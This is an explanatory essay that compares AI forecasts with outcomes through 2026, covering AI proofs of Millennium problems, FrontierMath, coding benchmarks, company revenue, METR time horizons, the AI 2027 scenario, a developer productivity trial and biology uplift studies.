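Forecasters can allow for a new method without knowing what it will be. One reader of Steinhardt's results pointed to LAMBADA, a test of guessing a passage's last word, on which the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its release. Few people had tried MATH by mid-2021, and benchmarks that few have tried often have easy gains left. Computer Go had likewise improved suddenly once a rich company took an interest. The reader thought forecasters should have given even a score of 80% by June 2022 more than a 5% chance, but admitted that this was hindsight. On this view, the forecasters' central guess was reasonable but their range was much too narrow.

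Others think the olympiad gold was predictable by 2025 without any special insight. *LLM Gold on the IMO was predictable using METR HCAST extrapolation* starts from measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, of how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model starts to fail too often. It takes a length of 20 minutes for a public model released three months before the olympiad. It adds six months because companies' internal models are ahead of public ones, and assumes that the length doubles every three months in mathematics:

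20 × 2^(9/3) = 160 minutes

Contestants have an average of 90 minutes per problem, so gold looks likely. But the argument is sensitive to its assumptions, which its author chose after the result. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it reaches 95 minutes, which is only just enough. At the seven-month pace METR had measured over the longer run, it reaches 49 minutes, and a forecaster would have expected the systems to fall short.

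## Research mathematics, 2024 to 2026

Unlike olympiad contestants, who know that a strong student can solve each problem in an afternoon, research mathematicians don't know whether a problem can be solved, and some of their problems have been open for over a century. Forecasters who wanted a clear test of AI in research often asked about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which the financier Landon Clay put up $1 million each in 2000. Grigori Perelman solved one, the Poincaré conjecture, but declined the money, as Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) recounts. The other six were still open at the start of 2026.

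### Forecasts for the Millennium problems

| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Forecast | What had to happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | AI researchers | 50% by about 2050 | AI can solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium problem |
| December 2024 | AI researchers | 50% by about 2054 | The same |
| Early 2025 | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Perhaps a year and a half away | DeepMind solves a Millennium problem |
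| August to September 2025 | Expert panel | 20.4% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | AI solves one or substantially helps, and the Clay Mathematics Institute accepts the solution |
| August to September 2025 | Superforecasters on the panel | 20.5% by 2030 | The same |
| Before September 2026 | 17 forecasters on Metaculus | 26.5% before 2030, 50% by December 2035 | An AI working independently solves one, and a peer-reviewed journal publishes the proof |

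AI researchers gave the latest dates. In 2023 they also estimated that AI was 22 years from proving theorems fit for a top journal, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. Todd reports that in December 2024 the median estimate among more than a thousand researchers was about 2054. That is around four years later than the 2023 group's date, although AlphaProof had reached silver-medal standard at the olympiad between the two estimates.

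AI solved a Millennium problem in September 2026. If a researcher in December 2024 thought there was an even chance of this happening by mid-2054, with a constant annual probability, their forecast implied a 1 − 0.5^(1.75/29.5), or about 4%, chance of it happening by September 2026. The same calculation applied to Rémi Coulom's Go forecast gives about 13% for AlphaGo's win, so the mathematics forecast would be a worse miss than his famous one.

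Hassabis's forecast was the closest. His year-and-a-half period ended in mid-2026, and the solution came about two months later, though from OpenAI. He gave no probability, and he had a company to promote. Todd names Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as one of the few others who predicted this kind of progress. Schmidt made his forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus dismissed it as "pure fantasy".

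Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) has had too few forecasters to be strong evidence. Still, their median date was nearly twenty years earlier than the researchers', even though the Metaculus question had stricter conditions.

### How the Clay Institute's rule changes the panel's forecasts

The panel's forecasts look better once one reads the small print. LEAP (2025), the panel's own report, gives the probabilities of 277 experts and 58 superforecasters that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. Five specialists would rule on what counts as substantial assistance. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, would have to accept the solution, and it has three conditions:

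1. A qualifying outlet must publish the solution.
2. At least two years must pass after publication.
3. Mathematicians around the world must generally accept it.

To count by the end of 2027, a solution therefore had to be published by the end of 2025, about three months after the panel answered. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster who had predicted steady doubling for driverless taxis, noticed this and gave 2% for 2027. He told the Forecasting Research Institute that finding the rule was "super satisfying" because it let him forecast almost zero. He was otherwise optimistic about AI's chances, giving 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. He had put a lot of weight on Hassabis's remark, and suspected that other panellists either hadn't seen it or were thinking of the waiting period.

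Todd, who joined the same panel, gave 7% for the end of 2027 and now calls this "woefully off". He did underestimate AI's ability, since he had doubted that it would have new ideas so soon. But if his forecast answered the panel's question, its Brier score will probably be excellent (0.07², or about 0.005), because the institute can hardly accept anything by then.

The experts' 20.4% for 2030 is harder to interpret, because it depends on how long they expected recognition to take. The table shows the probability they would have given to a solution within twelve months of the panel's answers, assuming a constant chance per year. The first solution came within those twelve months.

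| Delay between publication and recognition | Last publication date that counts by the end of 2030 | Chance of a solution within twelve months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | End of 2028 | 7% |
| 3 years | End of 2027 | 9% |
| 4 years | End of 2026 | 16% |

By the 10% standard, the result was a surprise to the median expert in the first two rows but not in the third. A longer delay is quite plausible, since seven years passed between the publication of Perelman's proof and the institute's announcement. If that happened again, the 2030 question would resolve as "no" because of the institute's delay, even though AI had solved a problem in 2026.

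### FrontierMath

A program can immediately mark answers to FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, because the correct answers are known. In August 2025 Todd forecast that the best score would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more optimistic than most of the panel. The best score was already 40% by the end of 2025, and it reached 94% by September 2026. This was one of two forecasts where the outcome fell outside Todd's stated range, and in both cases AI progressed faster than forecast.

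The change was even quicker on Tier 4, the hardest set of problems. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score rose from about 5% at the tier's launch in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

Todd gives two reasons for the miss. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he set many of his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, in case the acceleration didn't last. He had also been thinking in percentage points instead of ratios. If a score doubles every six months, it goes from 5% to 40% in a year and a half. Someone who saw the rise from 5% to 10% and expected another five points every six months would have predicted 20%.

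Many people, including Todd, doubted that a high score would carry over to open problems. Mayland thought Tier 4 was closer to the Millennium problems than the olympiad was, but found it hard to draw conclusions because those problems demand deep thought over very long periods. The doubt was reasonable, because a FrontierMath problem has an answer that its author found, whereas an open problem might not be solvable with any known method.

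### The Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = ν∇²u − ∇p + f,  with ∇·u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p is its pressure, ν is its viscosity and f is any outside force. The term (u·∇)u can concentrate motion into smaller and smaller regions, while the viscosity term smooths it out. Mathematicians wanted to know whether viscosity always keeps an initially smooth three-dimensional flow smooth, or whether the flow can develop a singularity, a point where the solution breaks down.

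On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), that an internal system had proved that smooth solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can break down. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) describes a solution in which a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest, and a vortex spirals inwards and stretches. The vortex's core shrinks and spins faster until the solution breaks down after a finite time, although the total energy stays finite. The Clay Institute states the problem in four versions, and OpenAI's system proved the two in which smooth solutions do not always exist.

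OpenAI had started only a week earlier. After rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, it set an unreleased model to work on all six. "We didn't expect it to solve any," the researcher Noam Brown said afterwards. The effort grew from about 100 copies of the model to as many as 10,000, which worked for 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages. Their combined running time was at most a century. Daily Baltic reports an estimated cost of at least $10 million.

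Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) judged the proof by far the most important that AI had produced. How much people contributed to it is disputed. The mathematicians who coordinated the run did not contribute as subject experts. But Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had spent nearly a year on closely related problems, using AI tools from Anthropic and OpenAI, and Buckmaster says that OpenAI began only after hearing about their work. He asked whether the model had been trained on their sessions with OpenAI's programming tool, and says he got no answer. According to The Pioneer, OpenAI said that neither its staff nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was released, but could not rule out that anonymised data from their sessions had helped to improve its models.

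### What Lean checks

OpenAI published a version of the proof in Lean, the language that AlphaProof used. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does this checking. Most proofs also draw on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems that human experts have vetted.

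Finding a proof is much harder than checking one. If a proof has 30 steps, with ten plausible moves at each, a program searching blindly faces 10³⁰ possible sequences, but the proof assistant's kernel has only 30 steps to check. Proving a theorem is therefore a checkable task even when nobody knows in advance whether the theorem is true.

The kernel can't tell whether the theorem is the one people care about. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard explains this in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), with a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that for all natural numbers a, b and c, and any n of at least 3,

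aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

This looks right, but Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the line as a meaningful statement, though it would reject any proof of it. Buzzard says that anyone assessing AI-written Lean code should ask four questions:

1. Does the formal statement match the theorem in ordinary language?
2. Does the code compile, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors?
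3. Does it prove exactly that statement?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in Lean itself?

The first question can take a lot of work to answer. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose human proof fills thousands of pages. Just defining the terms in the theorem's statement takes about 5,600 lines of code, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The fourth question also matters, because bugs in the kernel have allowed proofs that 0 = 1. Running the proof through several independently written checkers guards against this, since they are unlikely to share a bug.

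A correct Lean proof also doesn't guarantee that an accompanying paper is correct. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that OpenAI's formal Navier–Stokes proof does not correspond to its written one. The formal proof establishes the theorem, but it doesn't show that each argument in the written version is correct.

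### Hundreds of results in October

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. About 290 of the theorems came with Lean code, though for around 38 of those the code didn't state the paper's main result. For example, the code for a paper on Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, proves only a corollary, which Xena still considers impressive. A sign error has since led to the retraction of three papers, none of which had Lean code.

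The release is some evidence that AI can do research mathematics without a program to check its work. More than half the papers had no formal proof, and only three out of several hundred had been retracted, though mathematicians had had just a few weeks to look for mistakes.

One paper proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the function's non-trivial zeros (the inputs at which it equals zero, apart from some well-understood ones) lie on a single line. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains what this means for the primes. If each whole number k above 1 were prime with probability 1/ln(k), the expected number of primes up to a million would be about 78,627. The true count is 78,498, a difference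 of 129. The hypothesis implies that the difference up to any number x never grows much faster than √x, which is 1,000 in this case.

OpenAI's paper showed that no zero is more than 3/8 away from the line. This limits the error to roughly x^(7/8), which is weaker than √x, but nobody had previously proved a limit of x to any fixed power below 1. Aaronson says the result already has most of the consequences for number theory that the full hypothesis would.

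Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that the 6 October release also included a major result in theoretical computer science, a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, improving even slightly on the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computing.

Three more OpenAI results followed on 26 October. One refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (Lance Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026). The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of setting n true-or-false variables to satisfy a list of conditions with three variables each. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ steps. Computer scientists had assumed that every method's running time must grow exponentially, like cⁿ for some c above 1, and had built many other results on this assumption. The new algorithm's running time grows more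 slowly than exponentially.

This surprise differs from the others because it was partly about mathematics rather than AI. A forecaster who knew that AI would settle the question in 2026 might still have got the answer wrong. The survey and panel questions did not name these problems, so the results were strictly unforecast.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He released about 17 million lines of Lean code but no paper, because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. A four-page note outlined the ideas, but specialists could not follow it. "It reads like it was written by an insane person," one specialist told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, adding that only the Lean code made it worth taking seriously.

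It took volunteers about a day to check the code. In Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they answer Buzzard's four questions:

- The statement was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it long before.
- Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same proof file.
- Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem proved was exactly Mathlib's statement.
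- Lean's own kernel and several independent checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Claude had written one of the checkers, according to Huxiu's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026), but the verdict didn't depend on that checker or on trusting Anthropic, which had listed its shares the day before the announcement. Alpöge admitted that the timing was bad and denied a commercial motive.

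A draft posted the same day shows how much difference a formal proof makes. Ravi Vakil of Stanford University posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of a more general form of the hypothesis, written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading it for months. Torres reports that within about eight hours of its posting, several readers had used AI models to find problems in it.

People contributed more to the Riemann proof than to most of OpenAI's results. Alpöge, a number theorist, worked with Claude for months. By his account, he pointed out the direction, while Claude found the key chain of steps and "far outpaced" him near the end. By contrast, most of the results in OpenAI's October release came from a single prompt. This difference affects how the forecasts are scored. The Riemann proof could count for the panel's question, which includes AI that "substantially" assists.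 The Navier–Stokes proof is a better candidate for the Metaculus question, which requires an AI operating independently, but the dispute over Buckmaster's work could become a dispute over how that question resolves.

Neither result has met the Clay Institute's conditions, and the prizes were still unclaimed on 3 December. OpenAI has said it won't seek one. Perelman's case suggests that this decision need not prevent recognition, since the institute accepted his proof even though he refused the award. Publication is the more serious obstacle for the Riemann proof, because somebody must first put it in a form a journal can print.

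### What mathematicians said, before and after

Most of the evidence about what mathematicians expected comes from surprise they reported afterwards. Two days after the October release, Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected signed comments. Tim Santens had thought of the quasi-Riemann result as "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer wrote that he was stunned to find a favourite trick of his in two of OpenAI's solutions, to problems that "could not be farther apart". In his introduction to Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026), Buzzard suspected that in 2024 he wouldn't have believed a description of mathematics in 2026.

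Buzzard was leading an effort to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean when Anthropic announced in September that one of its models had finished first, as he describes in Xena's *FLT* (2026). The model used an older version of the proof and wrote 13 million lines of code. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory when he tried to check the code, so Anthropic let him use a machine with 96 processor cores.

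Mathematicians who were surprised by AI's progress did not necessarily welcome it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026) reported that mathematicians were divided between excitement and worry that people would understand less and stop trying. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) accept that AI has become "remarkably good at proving theorems" but fear that a rush to formalise everything could do lasting damage.

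Older statements are vaguer. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), Aaronson recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have called AI solving Millennium problems a sign that it was time to panic. They clearly thought this was remote, but this is his memory of a general attitude, and nobody gave a date. At a dinner on 19 November 2026, someone asked him whether a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was still several years away, and he answered that one could no longer be sure of such things. Alpöge announced the proof the next day.

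A reader of Aaronson's blog was one of the few people with a recorded forecast for the Riemann hypothesis. He or she had bet another reader a penny that somebody would settle it by the end of 2027, and the winner let the loser keep the penny.

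## Coding, biology and revenue, 2025 and 2026

A correct proof is useful in itself, so an AI system that proves theorems already does part of a mathematician's job. In programming and biology, though, a system can do well on a test and still be little help at work. Since late 2024, forecasters have predicted both test scores and practical effects, and many of the outcomes are now known.

### What 421 people expected of 2025

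The website AI Digest collected forecasts for 2025 from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Four of the benchmarks it asked about involve programming or using a computer. RE-Bench has seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research, where the supplied code scores 0 and a strong human solution scores 1. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real programming problems, and Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions. OSWorld tests simple office jobs, such as adding page numbers to a document. The table uses figures from Epoch AI, which helped analyse the results.

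| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Result for 2025 | 80% ranges that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
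| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% | 73% |

Most respondents found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. About three-quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, whereas the researchers surveyed in 2023 had said 2047. Such a group would probably overestimate progress, so its underestimates are more informative than its overestimates. Respondents who expected such machines by 2030 did about as well on the benchmark questions as those who expected them later.

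About a third of the respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Across all seven questions, 77% of these ranges did contain it, so the respondents were only slightly overconfident. They did worst on revenue, which fell outside 42% of the ranges and so was a surprise by the 10% standard for the people who gave those ranges.

Some of the errors came from the starting values. AI Digest told respondents that the best Cybench score was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45%. On SWE-bench, some respondents started too high. They reasoned from the 71.7% that OpenAI reported when it announced its o3 model partway through the survey, which AI Digest didn't count because o3 had been allowed five attempts at each problem. FrontierMath forecasts made before the o3 announcement were well below the eventual result, and those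 made afterwards were somewhat above it, so the accuracy of the median was partly luck.

SWE-bench is another checkable task on which forecasters overestimated progress. Respondents correctly pointed out that it suited reasoning models and that companies were working hard to raise their scores. Epoch AI couldn't fully explain why the best score stopped at 80.9%, since the models it had tested had collectively solved 87% of the problems.

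### Risk levels set by OpenAI

AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would report higher risk levels for its models. Under a 2023 framework, the company rated them low, medium, high or critical in four areas.

| Area | Change in question | Median probability | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Acting autonomously | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
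| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | None, because OpenAI dropped the category |

These outcomes are OpenAI's classifications of its own products, so they are weaker evidence than benchmark scores. They also depend on OpenAI's definitions of risk, which it changed in April 2025. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) concluded that the weapons question could no longer be resolved. Epoch AI later counted it as a "yes" because GPT-5.2 seems to have met the old definition of high risk. Some forecasts also reflected respondents' belief that OpenAI would be reluctant to report a higher risk.

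On the three questions with a resolution, the median probabilities have a Brier score of

(0.4² + 0.35² + 0.7²) / 3 ≈ 0.26

which is about what a person would get by answering 50% each time.

### The revenue forecasts

Annualised revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. The survey's median forecast for the three companies was barely half the actual figure. Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* shows almost the same forecast, $16.3 billion, though from only eight people.

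An outdated starting value again explains part of the miss. The $4.7 billion that AI Digest supplied included an OpenAI figure from August 2024. By the end of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had combined revenue of about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to grow 3.4 times. The same growth from $6.4 billion gives about $22 billion, which closes roughly 40% of the gap. The rest came from underestimating growth, which was nearly fivefold.

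Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, made the same mistake. She predicted $17 billion, yet she was too optimistic about nearly every benchmark. She noted on the blog Planned Obsolescence that this reverses the conventional wisdom that people underestimate test scores and overestimate practical usefulness.

Revenue in 2026 has also grown faster than superforecasters expected. They forecast, according to Todd, that OpenAI and Anthropic would reach a combined $90 billion by the end of the year, and the companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion may prove too high. Revenue is an imperfect measure of usefulness, however, because customers can pay for a tool that helps them less than they believe.

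### The expert panel on programming and work

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has mostly underestimated progress in programming, although its forecasts for driverless taxis look too high. In November and December 2025, the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of very difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

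The five-year forecast lasted a few weeks, but the number of problems involved was small. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the set had 15 problems and that GPT-5.2 had solved five. Each of the best earlier models had solved one. In effect, the median expert had expected AI to solve two of the 15 by the end of 2026. Todd gives a higher score, 53%, for the end of 2025. Both scores are far above the forecast, and they may differ because the problems on the site change over time.

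The panel also forecast METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human. When the panel began answering on 20 April 2026, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the median forecasts for the end of the year as 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

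A calculation shows what the forecasters had probably assumed. If the horizon doubles every seven months, METR's longer-run pace, then after the 8.4 months from 20 April to the end of December it reaches

1.5 × 2^(8.4/7) ≈ 3.4 hours

which is the experts' figure. Doubling every four months gives about 6.4 hours, close to Todd's forecast of six. The disagreement was therefore about which past trend to continue.

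Cotra's forecast for the horizon at 50% success also soon looked too low. On 14 January 2026, when the record was just under five hours, her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. By February, METR's estimate for a new model was about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), she called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by December. That guess may be impossible to check, because METR's test had only 19 tasks longer than eight hours, and its 95% range for the February model already ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

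The panel also underestimated the use of AI at work, though by less. *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030* gives the panel's median forecasts as 4% of American work hours in 2025, 8% in 2027 and 18% in 2030. Todd puts the 2025 figure at 5.7%. Like the share of taxi rides in driverless cars, this is a measure of adoption, but the forecast for taxi rides was too high. An office worker can start using a chatbot without waiting for anyone to build a car or grant a permit.

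### Who was furthest out?

Todd's October 2026 review found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress more than AI experts had. Company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they predicted would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

Todd also scores his own forecasts, and three of the five outcomes fell within his stated ranges. The comparison is informal, and the company leaders weren't answering the same questions as the panel. Many of the forecasts were for the end of 2026, so the tally has the usual bias towards underestimates that comes from scoring early. The benchmark questions also overlap.

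Superforecasters don't rank below experts on every question. In the spring of 2026, the median superforecaster expected an 80% time horizon of eight hours by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert. Most forecasters were also right to expect no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one.

### The AI 2027 scenario

One well-known forecast expected AI to progress faster than it did. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and rapidly becomes superhuman. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored the scenario, which they had helped to write. They estimated a pace for each measurable prediction, with 1 meaning that progress matched the scenario and 0.5 that it was half as fast. For example, the scenario had OpenAI worth $500 billion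 in June 2025, two months after publication. The company reached that value in October, six months after publication, so by this simple calculation its pace was about a third.

They put the overall pace at about 65% in February 2026 and revised it to about 75% in July. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70 to 90%.

| Prediction | Scenario | Outcome |
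|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Largest AI company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |

Part of the improvement may come from a change in what the team counted. For the August estimate it removed old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores and, with them, the slow SWE-bench result. The figure also depends on the method of averaging. In February the median over individual predictions was 84%, but Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average within categories first, which gave a lower figure.

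The largest miss was public concern about AI, which AI 2027 overestimated, as AI Digest's respondents had. AI 2027 also overestimated how much AI was speeding up research, partly because it assumed a speed-up in early 2025 that its forecasters now think was too high. But the scenario described the course they thought single most likely, and their median expectation was slower, so a pace somewhat below 1 is a smaller error than it looks. Todd ranks the scenario among the most accurate forecasts of the period, even though it was too fast, because most of the others were too slow by a wider margin.

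### A speed-up that went the wrong way

How much AI speeds up research depends on how much it helps programmers, and the best-known experiment on this contradicted the forecasts. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers for METR. The programmers worked on large, mature software projects that they had contributed to for five years on average. Each programmer listed real tasks, and a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI tools on each one. They completed 246 tasks between February and June 2025.

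The researchers asked for forecasts of the change in average completion time,

S = (time with AI allowed / time without AI) − 1

and offered the outside experts up to $50, or in some cases $100, for accuracy.

| Forecaster | Forecast change in time | A one-hour task would take |
|---|---|---|
| 34 economics experts | −39% | 37 minutes |
| 54 machine-learning experts | −38% | 37 minutes |
| The programmers, beforehand | −24% | 46 minutes |
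| The programmers, looking back | −20% | 48 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% | 71 minutes |

The 95% range for the result was +2% to +39%, so the direction of the effect is fairly certain but its size is not. The experts gave single figures without probabilities, so nobody can tell whether the result met the 10% standard. The programmers predicted quite well which tasks would take longest. They misjudged only the effect of AI, and still did so after months of using the tools.

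Screen recordings show that, with AI allowed, the programmers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking the output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The projects averaged over a million lines of code and had strict standards, many of them unwritten. Becker and colleagues had early evidence that AI agents working alone could often write the core of a solution but left out documentation or tests. Much of that work would pass a benchmark that only runs the code, but a project's maintainers would send it back.

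Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to other programmers. People working on small new projects, or in unfamiliar code, may well gain from AI. But the forecasters had full details of the setting and still expected a large benefit.

Starting in August 2025, METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. AI now seemed to cut completion time by 18% for ten people from the first trial, with a range from 38% less to 9% more, and by 4% for the 47 newcomers, with a range that also included zero. METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speedup. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and others declined to take part. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably made this worse. Programmers who ran several AI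 agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

The experts in 2025 may therefore have been right about the direction but early, though the trial can't establish how early. Programmers' own estimates are a poor substitute for measurement. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead cite an internal survey from April 2026 in which Anthropic's staff put their average speed-up in coding at four times, while METR's follow-up estimates correspond to between 1.04 and 1.2 times. The staff had better tools by then and may do work better suited to AI, but the programmers in the first trial also believed they were going faster when they were going slower.

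### Virology on paper

In biology, forecasters underestimated AI on a written test and then overestimated how much it would help beginners in a laboratory. The test is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about troubleshooting experiments. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 leading general forecasters, when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on it. Most said after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had matched the best team by April 2025, according to the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

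*AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that individual experts scored 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while o3 scored 43.8% overall. When o3 answered the same questions as each expert, it outscored 94% of the experts.

Some of this error came from forecasters not knowing what AI could already do. Even SecureBio, which helped to create the test, was surprised by how early AI had caught up. *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that models had begun to overtake experts about a year before SecureBio's staff found out. Forecasters who didn't know this could hardly have predicted well when AI would meet the harder standard of matching the best team. As with Cybench, nobody had given them an up-to-date score to start from.

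### Beginners in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, run between June and August 2025. One group could use the internet but no language models, while the other could also use models without the usual safety filters. Everyone worked without human guidance for eight weeks on practical tasks relevant to biological misuse.

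Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within chance. Before the results were known, 77 forecasters predicted both success rates. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) compares their predictions with the results.

| Group | Median forecast, internet only | Median forecast, internet and AI | Implied effect of AI |
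|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 times |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2 times |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 times |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 times |

The medians of the 30 biosecurity experts fell between those of the other two groups. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology*, by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, says the results surprised many experts. Here, recorded forecasts support the claim, at least in the everyday sense of "surprised".

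Few participants in either group succeeded, so the trial measured the effect of AI only roughly. The 95% range for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the 2.3 implied by the forecasts. The results do rule out the predicted success rate of 27%, which would have meant about 21 successes among the people with AI instead of four. Hong and colleagues also combined the data from all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on the core tasks by 1.3, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.4. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it carries less weight than the main comparison. People with AI also tended to get further through the tasks, even when they didn't finish.

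If that estimate is right, the virologists mainly misjudged what beginners could do. Their forecasts of success rates were the least accurate of any group's, but the effect of AI those forecasts implied was almost exactly the model's estimate. Superforecasters predicted the success rates most accurately but overestimated the effect of AI.

The participants with AI did use the models, sending an average of 23 prompts a day, but both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it grew more convinced that it would have helped. A written test measures how well a model answers a well-posed question, but a beginner has to work out what to ask, recognise a wrong answer and then do the task by hand.

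After seeing the results of the trial, which used models from mid-2025, the forecasters predicted that 7% of people with AI would succeed in a repeat with 2026 models, and 11% with 2030 models. These forecasts are cautious, given that the forecasters had recently underestimated AI's test scores.

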